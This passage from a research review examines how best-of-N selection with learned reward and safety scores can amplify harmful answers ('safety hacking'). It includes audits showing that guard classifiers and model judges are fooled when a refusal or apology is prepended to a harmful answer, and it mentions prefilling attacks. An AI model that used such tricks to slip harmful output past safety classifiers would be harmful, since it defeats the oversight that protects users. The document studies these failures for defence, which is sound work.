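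The theorem leaves out cases in which neither group dominates at the top, but a result from Iyengar covers them. When a system returns the highest-scoring candidate, the chance that it is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the top of the score range. The rate of safety hacking therefore approaches the unsafe share among the accepted answers with the highest rewards. If that share settles at 20%, so does the rate, even if only 1% of all accepted answers are unsafe.

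Picking the top-scoring answer can therefore be better or worse than picking at random among accepted answers, and Iyengar found both in data on correctness. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer that a combination of verifiers scored highest was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per candidate. The score in these tests is meant to measure correctness. Because a helpfulness reward is not meant to measure safety, there is even less reason to assume that its highest-scoring answers are safe.

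The tails can also differ from prompt to prompt. If the condition of Theorem 4.2 holds for 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least 5%, whatever happens on the rest. To check the condition, a developer would need enough samples per prompt to see the upper tail of both groups. This is difficult for B because its samples are rare if the filter works well.

### Small average errors are not enough

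Corollary 4.3 concerns how little the average accuracy of the two models guarantees. Its example has only two possible answers, both of which pass the filter:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 1 − ε | ε |
| True safety | 1 | 0 |
| Learned safety score | 1 | b (exactly at the threshold) |
| True reward | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0 | ξ, any positive number |

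Both models are exactly right about the safe answer, so their average errors come entirely from the unsafe one. The root-mean-square error is b√ε for the safety score and ξ√ε for the reward, and both shrink to zero with ε. But the unsafe answer wins whenever the system draws it, because the ranking uses only the order of the rewards and ξ is above zero. The probability of safety hacking is therefore

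1 − (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1 − e^(−Nε),

and a budget of N = (1/ε)·log(1/δ) is enough to make it at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 1/10,000 and a threshold of 0.95, the safety score's root-mean-square error is 0.0095, which would look excellent in an audit. Yet drawing about 30,000 samples raises the chance of an unsafe answer to 95%. For any nonzero ε, a large enough N makes an unsafe answer likely, but for a fixed N the risk is at most Nε, so it goes to zero as ε does. At N = 256, this system returns the unsafe answer about 2.5% of the time, which is far from certain failure but some 250 times more often than without selection. Reducing ε therefore lowers the risk, as long as N doesn't grow in proportion.

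The corollary is an existence proof, and its example is roughly a worst case. The two answers have the same true reward, so even the smallest positive error decides the ranking. In a real system the safe answers would vary, and some would probably score higher than the flawed one.

### A toy simulation

Wachi and colleagues simulate a less extreme case with three classes of answer. The threshold is 0.8, and the reward errors are Gaussian with mean zero.

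| Class | Probability | Safety score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, accepted | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: unsafe, accepted | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C: rejected | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Unsafe answers make up 2.5% of the accepted ones. Each has a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for each safe accepted answer, but the reward model's scores for unsafe answers are much noisier. In 5,000 trials at each N, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. The average true reward therefore fell from about 0.786 to 0.200. When the answer was instead chosen at random from the accepted ones, the unsafe share stayed near 2.5% at every N, so nearly all of the increase came from amplification by the reward ranking.

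Most of the damage occurs at large N. With the same settings, the calculated rate is about 10% at N = 64 and just under 30% at N = 256. With few samples, the system often has no answer from B to choose, and when it has one, a safe answer usually outscores it.

Two controls support the proposed causes of the effect. Removing class B made safety hacking impossible, and none occurred at any N. When both accepted classes had the same error spread of 0.2, the rate of safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32, because the safe class had the higher average reward and no disadvantage in the tail. In this setting, drawing more candidates removed the few unsafe answers that the filter had let through.

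The result is sensitive to the spread of the errors for unsafe answers. At N = 8,192, the failure rate was 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 0.9998 with 1.2. Theorem 4.2 also predicts eventual failure at 0.3, which is still larger than the safe class's 0.2. But a calculation from the toy's other settings suggests that failure would reach even odds only at tens of trillions of samples, and that the rate at N = 8,192 would be well under 1%. Failure that is certain asymptotically can therefore be rare at practical sample sizes.

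The simulation has the adverse tails built in, so it cannot show how common they are. With real reward models the rate could rise or fall, and in the same authors' language-model experiment it rose under one and fell under another.

### Searches that use the scores along the way

The N-th powers in Theorem 4.1 come from drawing every candidate independently from the same distribution. The theorem also covers an agent's sequences of actions, as long as the system draws complete sequences independently and scores them only afterwards.

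Many systems use scores while they are still generating candidates. Beam search extends the partial answers that score best, tree search draws more samples from promising branches, and self-refinement rewrites an answer in response to feedback. These adaptive methods change the distribution of later candidates, so Ψ_A and Ψ_B no longer stay fixed as N grows. If partial answers with high rewards tend to lead to group B, the search will produce such answers more often than independent sampling would, and the system may reach the same failure with far fewer candidates. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive methods amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they prove nothing about these methods. A search whose early scores favour safe continuations could instead draw fewer candidates from B.

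## Audits: the mistakes safety scorers make

The damage selection can do depends on which harmful answers a scorer accepts and how low it scores them. Researchers audit a scorer by running it on answers that people have already judged and counting the disagreements. Most of these audits cover *guard classifiers*, which label an answer harmful or harmless and usually serve as filters, or general language models prompted to judge safety. Few cover cost models, but developers can use any of these scorers to choose between candidates, so their mistakes matter here too.

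### Harmless answers scored as harmful

The most detailed audit of a cost model comes from Pandit and colleagues, who built a competing one. They compared the Safe RLHF cost model with their own, which learns from safety labels alone. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the Safe RLHF model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 harmless ones (91%). A version of their model with the same training data wrongly flagged 22 harmless answers and missed 8 harmful ones.

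These figures give the Safe RLHF model an accuracy of 57.8%, far below the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported for their unified model. The two teams may have tested different versions, but the errors also look like the result of a misplaced threshold. The original model separates safe from unsafe answers at zero on an unbounded scale, whereas Pandit and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 without explaining the conversion. In six of their printed examples, the one answer that people labelled unsafe scores 0.839, and the five harmless ones score between 0.598 and 0.800. A cut-off of 0.5 marks all six as unsafe, which is wrong for five of them, even though the harmful answer scores highest.

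The results on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, fit the same explanation. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. When scoring replies from a language model trained with Safe RLHF, the Safe RLHF cost model agreed with the benchmark on only 18 of the harmless prompts. It also recognised only 14 correct refusals of the harmful prompts, while people counted 179. Pandit and colleagues blame keywords, and a refusal can repeat the alarming words in a prompt. But a misplaced threshold would also explain why the model rejected nearly everything, including refusals. Rescoring each answer with the keyword replaced would help to separate the two explanations.

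A misplaced threshold ruins a filter but does not affect cost-only selection, which uses only the order of the scores. For cost-only selection, the most useful part of the audit is the small group of answers that the cost model accepted, because they had the lowest scores. All 44 accepted answers in the first test were harmless. In another test, experts judged the Safe RLHF-trained language model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The cost model accepted 94 of these answers, of which 8 (8.5%) were harmful. It also accepted 230 answers from Pandit and colleagues' own language model, of which 13 (5.7%) were harmful.

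These numbers are small (8 out of 94 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%), and the answers come from different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. They are still the closest thing to a measurement of how harmful a cost model's lowest-scoring answers are. The model's strictness also did little to reduce the share of harmful answers among those it accepted. That share was 8.5%, compared with 9.2% for Pandit and colleagues' model, which accepted 786 of the same answers, more than eight times as many.

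The human labels may favour the newer model. A small team wrote and labelled much of that model's training data, and the team's rule was to label an answer unsafe if it could be used maliciously, whatever the user's intent. One answer labelled unsafe suggests that characters in a dystopian novel could evade surveillance with secret codes or the Tor browser. Other annotators might well have called it harmless.

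### Harmful answers scored as safe

Guard classifiers tend to make the opposite mistake, missing harmful answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless answers once incomplete examples are removed. The guards missed 19% to 38% of the harmful answers. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that they wrongly flagged only about 2% to 6% of the harmless ones. On a second test set with 394 harmful answers, seven of the guards missed 8% to 51%.

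A classifier can make some of these misses because it has learned to treat refusal phrases as evidence of safety. Language models with safety training usually refuse harmful requests, so these phrases appear mostly in harmless answers. In the training data for WildGuard, a safety classifier, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled harmless.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added one sentence to the start of each harmful answer and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The last two columns of the table give the share of all harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

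| Guard | Missed before any change | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 32.6% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 25.9% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 24.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 28.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 35.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful answers before refusals were added to them. More complete refusals undid more of these detections. Adding "I cannot" flipped the verdict from harmful to safe on 4.6% of the harmful answers, "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4%, and the version with an apology flipped 37.7%, more than half of those WildGuard had caught. The words "fulfill your request" alone flipped none, so the guard was responding to the refusal rather than to any extra text.

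Refusals also flipped verdicts when they came at the end of an answer, changing 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts on harmful answers and 39.1% of LlamaGuard3 1B's in the second test set. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by an average of six to seven percentage points.

The two Nemotron guards responded to refusals at barely more than the control rate. They were trained on data from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers. Many of these explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing. This supports the idea that the shortcut comes from the training data, although the guards also differ in other ways.

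Five of the guards also classify whether an answer is a refusal. When an added refusal changed the harm verdict, it changed the refusal verdict in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. The guards therefore often labelled an answer harmless while still classifying it as complying with the request.

Answers that mix a refusal with harmful content also occur naturally. Pandit and colleagues quote a reply about money laundering that calls it highly illegal, advises against it and then explains how to move the money through a series of accounts. If a reference model gives such replies even occasionally, a cost model with the same weakness could select them from a large batch. Feng and colleagues measured how guards respond to these answers, but not how often language models produce them.

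### Apologies, sources and length

Model judges have similar weaknesses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how well 11 general language models, all from 2024 or earlier, judge which of two answers is safer. Their dataset has 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child abuse material. Three people judged each pair.

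In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy of itself that opened with an apology. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points (the copy's wins minus its losses), and nine of the 11 judges preferred it by at least 39 points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In the other test, the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers raised that model's win rate by at most 15 points.

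The first test is the better guide to best-of-N when a prompt produces many answers that are about equally harmful, and the second is better when the answers differ a lot in content. In the first case, an apology could easily decide which answer is selected.

Other surface features mattered less or had the opposite effect to the one people might expect:

- A false claim of authority, such as an invented source, lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points.
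- Rewording an answer at greater length, with the same meaning, changed the win rate by no more than 2 points.
- An offer of further help at the end also changed it by no more than 2 points.
- Swapping the order of the two answers changed it by up to 29 points. A cost model that scores one answer at a time can't have this bias.

The judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by features such as apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels just by detecting apologies. Larger models weren't consistently more robust either.

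Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of answers raised the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberate attacks on the judges made some of them classify every harmful answer as safe.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

WildGuard's overall accuracy on WildGuardTest works out to about 93%, but that figure does not reveal that adding a refusal could undo half of its detections. Overall accuracy can also obscure a high false positive rate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reports 78% accuracy for a guard that handles images and text, and a false positive rate of 47%, which the paper calls low.

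A cost model's accuracy on one test set may not carry over to another, even before the model is used to select answers. Pandit and colleagues' cost model was 98% accurate on 48 held-out examples and caught all 21 harmful answers among them. In the expert review of answers to 1,000 prompts, it accepted 72 harmful answers from the language model trained with Safe RLHF. The experts judged at least 714 of those 1,000 answers safe, so at most 286 were harmful, and the cost model missed at least a quarter of the harmful ones.

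*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs and found that nearly all of them showed a high risk of failure on safety questions. The results again depended on the benchmark. For some models, the total risk was several times higher on the safety part of RewardBench 2 than on the safety part of RM-Bench.

Selection makes a scorer's mistakes a bigger problem because it changes which answers matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence by auditing judges that researchers use to measure attacks on language models. The audit used five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, and people labelled only the outputs that one judge had scored as harmful. Four other judges then scored the same outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three of these four judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, when guessing would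 give 50%. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people.

Part of that drop is expected because the first judge had already removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals. But best-of-N also removes the easy cases when it keeps only the candidate with the most favourable score. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge, a harmful answer had only a 48% to 64% chance of outscoring a harmless one, depending on the attack.

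One of the attacks is a form of best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. It returns the output that a judge scores as most harmful, so it tends to select harmless outputs that look harmful. In one comparison it seemed to be the most successful attack, but correcting for the judge's false alarms made it the least successful. Selecting for *low* cost should favour the opposite mistake, harmful answers that look safe. The audit supports this mechanism but doesn't show how common that mistake would be.

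It also gives a reason to be careful when using one model to check another's choices. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If a cost model and a judge are both biased towards apologetic answers, the judge will approve the harmful answers that the cost model selected.

### What an audit should sample

An audit of a selection system should use the system's own reference model and the kinds of prompts it will receive. For each prompt, people would label the selected answer and, as a baseline, one unselected answer.

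If reviewers read about 300 returned answers and found them all harmless, they could rule out a harmful rate above 1% with 95% confidence. At N = 256, the system would have to generate and score 76,800 candidates to produce those answers, but people would read only the 300 returned answers and the 300 unselected ones. Random answers would be a poor substitute for the returned ones, because very few of them score as low.

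Existing checks fall short of this. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes testing the first Safe RLHF cost models on a held-out tenth of the dataset, which measures accuracy on ordinary answers from the same source. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* used one cost model for both training and evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the model might misjudge some answers because of its data, and compares the model's judgments with GPT-4's on 100 examples. Even if the model had made no errors on 100 examples, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

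Pandit and colleagues asked an expert to label the answers selected by best-of-10 on 80 prompts. The expert judged 31 of the 80 answers from the Safe RLHF system harmful, compared with 4 of the 80 from their own system. But the two systems also used different language models, and there were no labels for unselected answers, so we can't tell from these results how many of the failures came from selection.

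For filter-then-rank, the auditors should apply the reward ranking too, because a random sample of accepted answers would show contamination but not amplification. They should also record how severe each harmful answer is.

### Scorers and languages without audits

Almost all the evidence on cost models comes from the Safe RLHF family, and researchers with a competing method did the most detailed audit. Feng and colleagues counted changed verdicts, not changes in score. Cost-only selection depends on how much a refusal lowers the score, so a phrase that never changes a verdict could still determine which candidate is selected.

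Researchers have rarely tested how an answer's length affects cost models. Dai and colleagues trained theirs with a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so longer answers are outside its training data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's reassuring result on length comes from general language models comparing two answers, and it may not hold for a cost model scoring one long answer.

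The added sentences and printed examples in the main audits are in English, even though one of the guards, Qwen3Guard, is meant for many languages. A refusal phrase could have a stronger or weaker effect in a language with less training data. All nine guards are public releases, so the results may not apply to companies' private classifiers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mostly covers single text exchanges and leaves out long conversations and systems that take actions.

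Newer judges may be less swayed by apologies than those from 2024, but they have other limits. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. For example, a hospital may not be able to make a judge allow frank advice about drug doses just by changing the instructions.

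## Experiments with more samples: whether harm falls or rises

An audit can find a scorer's mistakes, but measuring how often they reach the user requires an experiment that selects answers using the scorer. The simplest design keeps the reference model and the scorers fixed, raises N, and has a judge rate the returned answers at each value of N. Researchers have mostly used this design to study general quality or accuracy, and rarely harm.

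### Earlier curves for quality and accuracy

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known curves of this kind. In their synthetic set-up, a "gold-standard" reward model replaced human annotators in labelling the data used to train proxy reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept improving, while the gold score rose and then fell.

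They summarised the rise and fall with fitted curves. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and measure the gold score from its starting level. For reinforcement learning the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it. The constant α sets the early gain and β the loss that builds up later. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score is back at its starting level when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. The 2024 paper found that the same formula also fits GPT-4's preferences among answers from models trained without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

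Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve for best-of-N, with its own α and β. Under both methods, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. At a given divergence, best-of-N had usually improved the gold score more than reinforcement learning had, and had also over-optimised the proxy more. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence as a smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as wide.

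The gold score is itself learned, so these curves show how one model's ratings diverge from another's. Huang and colleagues instead used problems with known answers. They drew about 20,000 answers to each problem and simulated best-of-N by resampling from them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they selected answers with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As N grew, accuracy first rose above that of a single answer and then declined, even though the selected answers' rewards kept increasing.

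The decline depended heavily on the scorer. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single unselected answer at N = 8,192, with Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. MMLU is a set of exam questions, here from mathematics and chemistry, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
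| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Accuracy fell below that of a single answer only with the smallest reward model, and on MMLU the loss was about as large as its margin of error. The gains in the other results show that very heavy selection on an imperfect score can still be much better than no selection, but they don't rule out over-optimisation, because accuracy could have been higher still at a smaller N. A cost model might have a similar peak, but we can't use curves for mathematical accuracy to locate it.

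### Filter-then-rank on harmful requests

Wachi and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on harm, using filter-then-rank. They collected harmful requests from three public benchmarks (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench), removed duplicates, and set aside 179 prompts for calibration and 714 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote 256 answers of up to 512 tokens to each prompt. Every selection method chose from the same answers, so differences between methods cannot come from one method having better samples to choose from.

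The filter was Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier. An answer passed if the classifier gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. The Beaver reward model, the helpfulness scorer from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the answers that passed. The judge was the HarmBench classifier. Wachi and colleagues tested nine values of N from 1 to 256 and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of each prompt's candidates.

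The judge called 9.1% of the returned answers unsafe at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256. The gap between this rate and the rate for randomly chosen accepted answers widened as N grew. This comparison is needed to attribute the increase to the ranking.

Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from another developer, and kept the same candidates, filter decisions and judge labels. With a single candidate there is nothing to rank, so the unsafe share at N = 1 was 9.1% with either model. Increasing N to 256 reduced it by a quarter with Skywork, to 6.8%, but had increased it by almost half with Beaver.

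### Why the two reward models gave opposite results

When the system returns an unsafe answer, there are two possibilities. Either every accepted candidate was unsafe, or there was a safe one and an unsafe one had a higher reward. If M_A and M_B are the highest rewards among the safe and unsafe accepted candidates, then

P(unsafe answer returned) = P(only unsafe candidates accepted) + P(both kinds accepted and M_B > M_A),

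where all three probabilities leave out cases in which the system abstains. The measured rates split as follows, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe candidates accepted | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe candidate outranked the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The extra samples improved the first row. At N = 256 a safe answer was nearly always available, and a perfect ranking would have reduced the unsafe rate to 1.6%. But Beaver ranked an unsafe answer above the safe ones in another 11.7% of cases, which more than offset the gain. The reward model does not affect the first row, so the whole difference between the two totals comes from ranking.

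The reward distributions fit this account. Among accepted answers, high Beaver scores were more common for unsafe answers than for safe ones, while high Skywork scores were more common for safe answers. Under the tail theorem, this comparison determines whether harm falls or rises with more samples. The reward models probably differ because Beaver learned to score helpfulness regardless of harm. Skywork may have learned to give harmful answers lower scores, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

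At N = 256, every ordering contains the same 256 candidates, so averaging over orderings no longer reduces the noise, and each rate is based on one selected answer per prompt. With 714 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for Beaver's rate and 0.9 for Skywork's. The gap between the two reward models is more than four standard errors, even if we treat the two rates as independent. The rise under Beaver is about 2.7 standard errors and the fall under Skywork about 1.7, if the rate at N = 1 is as precise as in the replication below. The conditions share their prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The influence of the reward model is therefore well supported, but the improvement under Skywork is less certain.

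Even if that improvement is real, it may not last beyond 256 samples. Wachi and colleagues point out that a reward model that favours safe answers over the range they tested is not guaranteed to do so for much larger N.

### A second filter, and the effect of abstentions

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver experiment with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma 2B. They set its threshold on the calibration prompts so that it accepted about the same share of answers as Llama Guard (82% versus 83%). The unsafe rate rose again, from 12.1% to 14.8%. Cases with only unsafe candidates fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, and cases in which an unsafe candidate outranked a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%.

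The pattern is the same, but the overall rise of 2.7 points is only about 1.6 standard errors by the same rough calculation. Wachi and colleagues treat this result as consistent with the main result, not as a replacement for it.

When ShieldGemma had accepted both safe and unsafe answers at N = 256, the reward model picked an unsafe one 35% of the time. These picks made up 13.8% of all cases with a returned answer, so both kinds must have been present in about 39% of those cases. In nearly all the rest, every accepted candidate was safe, so no ranking could have done harm. Extra samples were therefore harmless for most prompts, but for a sizeable minority the reward model had a real chance of picking an unsafe answer, a difference the average doesn't show.

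The replication also reports that the system abstained from answering 14.2% of requests at N = 1 and 1.3% at N = 256. Out of every 100 requests, unsafe answers rose from about 10 to about 15 and safe answers from about 75 to 84, so more sampling turned abstentions into answers of both kinds. Abstaining is a safe outcome for a harmful request, so an unsafe-answer rate calculated only over answered requests understates the increase in harm.

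The same adjustment makes the improvement with Skywork smaller. If Llama Guard accepted 83% of the test answers, as it did on the calibration prompts, about 7.5% of all requests received an unsafe answer at N = 1. With Skywork at N = 256, at most 6.8% did, so harm per request still falls, but by about one point instead of more than two.

All of these comparisons start from an answer that has already passed the filter, so they show what happens when a filtered system draws more samples, but not whether the system at N = 256 is more or less harmful than the reference model with no filter. They also come from one reference model and requests chosen to be harmful. The rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where most requests are innocent.

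### How far to trust the judge

The judge in this experiment is another imperfect model, and no one checked the selected answers by hand. According to *SafeStart* (2026), the HarmBench classifier counts an answer as harmful only if it contains more than a minimal instance of the behaviour requested, so it can miss answers that give a little help. It can also label harmless answers as harmful. If it tended to do so for long, engaged answers, and Beaver rated such answers well, some of the measured rise would come from the judge's mistakes. The reward swap can't settle this, because both reward models were tested against the same labels.

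Wachi and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as a second evaluator. Its average score for the selected answers also fell as N grew, while their Beaver rewards rose. But GPT-5 mini was told to give zero to both unsafe and useless answers, so the decline could reflect more harm, less usefulness or both.

A newer judge might not remove the doubt. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested on ten harmful answers that another safety judge had confidently missed. Both caught only one, and it was the same answer. Human labels for the 714 answers selected at N = 256 and another 714 at N = 1 would be a modest addition to an experiment that had already generated more than 228,000 candidates.

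### High safety with ten samples

The most favourable result for selection comes from Pandit and colleagues, who report that ten samples are enough for over 90% safe answers with their own system, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. Their rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

reward − λ · max(cost − d, 0),

where d is the safety threshold. A cost below d makes no difference, and a cost above it counts against the answer in proportion to the excess. The rule thus falls between a filter and the ordinary weighted score.

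The figures come from the expert who reviewed the best-of-10 answers to 80 prompts. Human labels avoid the worry about model judges, but a single expert's labels have their own idiosyncrasies. The counts also contain a small error. For Safe RLHF, the paper lists 49 safe answers, 76 helpful ones and 44 that were both, which implies 81 different answers when there were only 80. An error this small would not affect the comparison.

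The larger problem is that N never changed, so there is no baseline. The closest substitute is another test in the paper, in which human evaluators rated one answer to each randomly chosen prompt.

| Language model and scorers | One answer, judged safe | Best of 10, judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 61% (49 of 80) |
| Pandit and colleagues | 93.6% | 95% (76 of 80) |

The prompts differ between the columns, so this is not a controlled comparison. With 80 prompts, the Safe RLHF result is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 72%. There could be a moderate effect in either direction that these figures don't show. But the new system was already very safe with one answer, probably because of its training.

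The Safe RLHF result is also a weaker test of a threshold than it appears. In the same team's audit, the Safe RLHF cost model classified most harmless answers as unsafe. If it did so here, nearly every candidate received a penalty, and the rule worked much like reward minus λ times cost. The expert's 31 harmful answers could then include some where a high reward outweighed the penalty and others where all ten candidates were harmful. Labels for the unselected candidates would distinguish the two cases.

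Pandit and colleagues also prove that if at least one candidate has a cost of d or less and λ is large enough, their rule selects an answer whose cost exceeds d by at most a small chosen amount. This guarantee applies to the learned cost, so a harmful answer with a low score satisfies it. They acknowledge that a larger N leads to the best answer only if the scores are accurate.

### Selecting on cost alone

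Both of these experiments use reward as well as safety scores, so neither tests selection by cost alone. A brief search found no study that tests this while raising N and measuring harm with an independent judge, though some come close.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers drew 16 answers at each turn, ranked them with a harmlessness model, and showed the two it ranked least harmful to people who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This is nearly cost-only selection, but the researchers tested no other sample size, so the experiment can't show whether harm was still falling at 16 samples or had already begun to rise.

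Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of sampling in *SAFFRON-1*. They attacked Llama 3 8B by writing the first ten tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, which makes refusal much less likely. Best-of-N then chose the continuation that Llama Guard 3 1B scored as safest. The share of successful attacks fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used, but around half still succeeded at about 90 trillion operations.

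This is the best available hint that harm falls when a system selects on safety alone, but it has several weaknesses. Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge where they describe this test. If it was the same Llama Guard model that chose the answers, the curve would mainly show the score improving. The continuations were at most 32 tokens long, too short for many harmful answers to develop. The test also probably used only 32 prompts, because the success rates printed for other methods in the same test, such as 0.781 and 0.562, are all multiples of 1/32. With that many prompts, an observed rate of one half is compatible with a true rate between about one third and two thirds.

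*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) offers older evidence on the narrower question of whether a score stops tracking harm. It compares automatic toxicity scores with human ratings, before and after filtering the model's output at test time. The rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.35 for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, and rose from 0.59 to 0.62 for a classifier based on the language model BERT. When the researchers had also filtered the training data, the correlations were 0.17 for Perspective API and 0.43 for the BERT classifier.

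Some of that drop is expected because filtering removes many of the easy cases. A weaker correlation after selection is still consistent with loss of tracking, but the result is mixed because one scorer got worse and the other held steady under the same filter. The comparison is also only between filtered and unfiltered text, so it doesn't show how the correlation changes as N grows.

Wachi and colleagues' data could fill much of this gap without new sampling. They already have a Llama Guard score for up to 256 candidates per prompt, and a HarmBench label for those that passed the filter. For each N, one could select the candidate with the safest Llama Guard score and look up its HarmBench label. This would show how harm changes with N when selection is based on safety alone, using a judge that had no part in the selection. Scoring the same candidates with a cost model would test cost-only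 selection itself, but the HarmBench judge would then also have to label any selected answers that Llama Guard had rejected.

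## Experiments with a heavier cost weight: what helpfulness is lost

Researchers can also put more pressure on the cost score by raising the cost weight λ while keeping the number of samples N fixed. As λ grows, ranking by reward minus λ times cost approaches ranking by cost alone, so experiments with a heavy weight are the closest substitute for the missing tests of cost-only selection.

### Why a growing weight leads to cost-only selection

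Dividing every candidate's weighted score by λ gives reward/λ − cost and does not change which candidate is selected. The reward term shrinks towards zero as λ grows, so for any batch of candidates there is some λ above which the lowest-cost candidate is always selected and reward only breaks ties in cost.

In the pickpocket example, the refusal replaces the full harmless answer when the cost weight exceeds 5/3, although the cost model already classifies both as safe.

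A lower-cost answer beats a more helpful one when λ exceeds the gap in reward divided by the gap in cost. The full answer leads by five points in reward, so at λ = 0.6 a rival would need a cost more than 8.3 points lower to beat it. At λ = 17, a cost 0.3 points lower is enough. Under the cost model's training loss, a gap of 0.3 implies only a 57% chance that annotators would judge the higher-cost answer more harmful. A very heavy weight therefore lets cost differences that barely predict annotators' judgments override large differences in helpfulness.

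The same reasoning limits what an experiment can discover. Suppose answer *a* wins at λ₁ and answer *b* wins from the same candidates at a larger weight λ₂. Since each answer won at its own weight,

λ₁ · (C(a) − C(b)) ≤ R(a) − R(b) ≤ λ₂ · (C(a) − C(b)).

Raising λ can change the selected answer from *a* to *b* only if neither the cost nor the reward of *b* is higher than that of *a*. Raising λ can therefore never increase the learned cost or the learned reward of the selected answer. If the same models select and evaluate the answers, a plot in which both fall as λ rises confirms only this arithmetic.

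### How LARA sets the weight

Chittepu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on the cost weight. Their method, LARA (short for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), starts from the same kind of constrained problem as Safe RLHF. Among all possible distributions π over answers, it looks for the one that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ reference model), subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The Kullback–Leibler term penalises moving away from the reference model, β sets the strength of that penalty, and τ is the safety budget.

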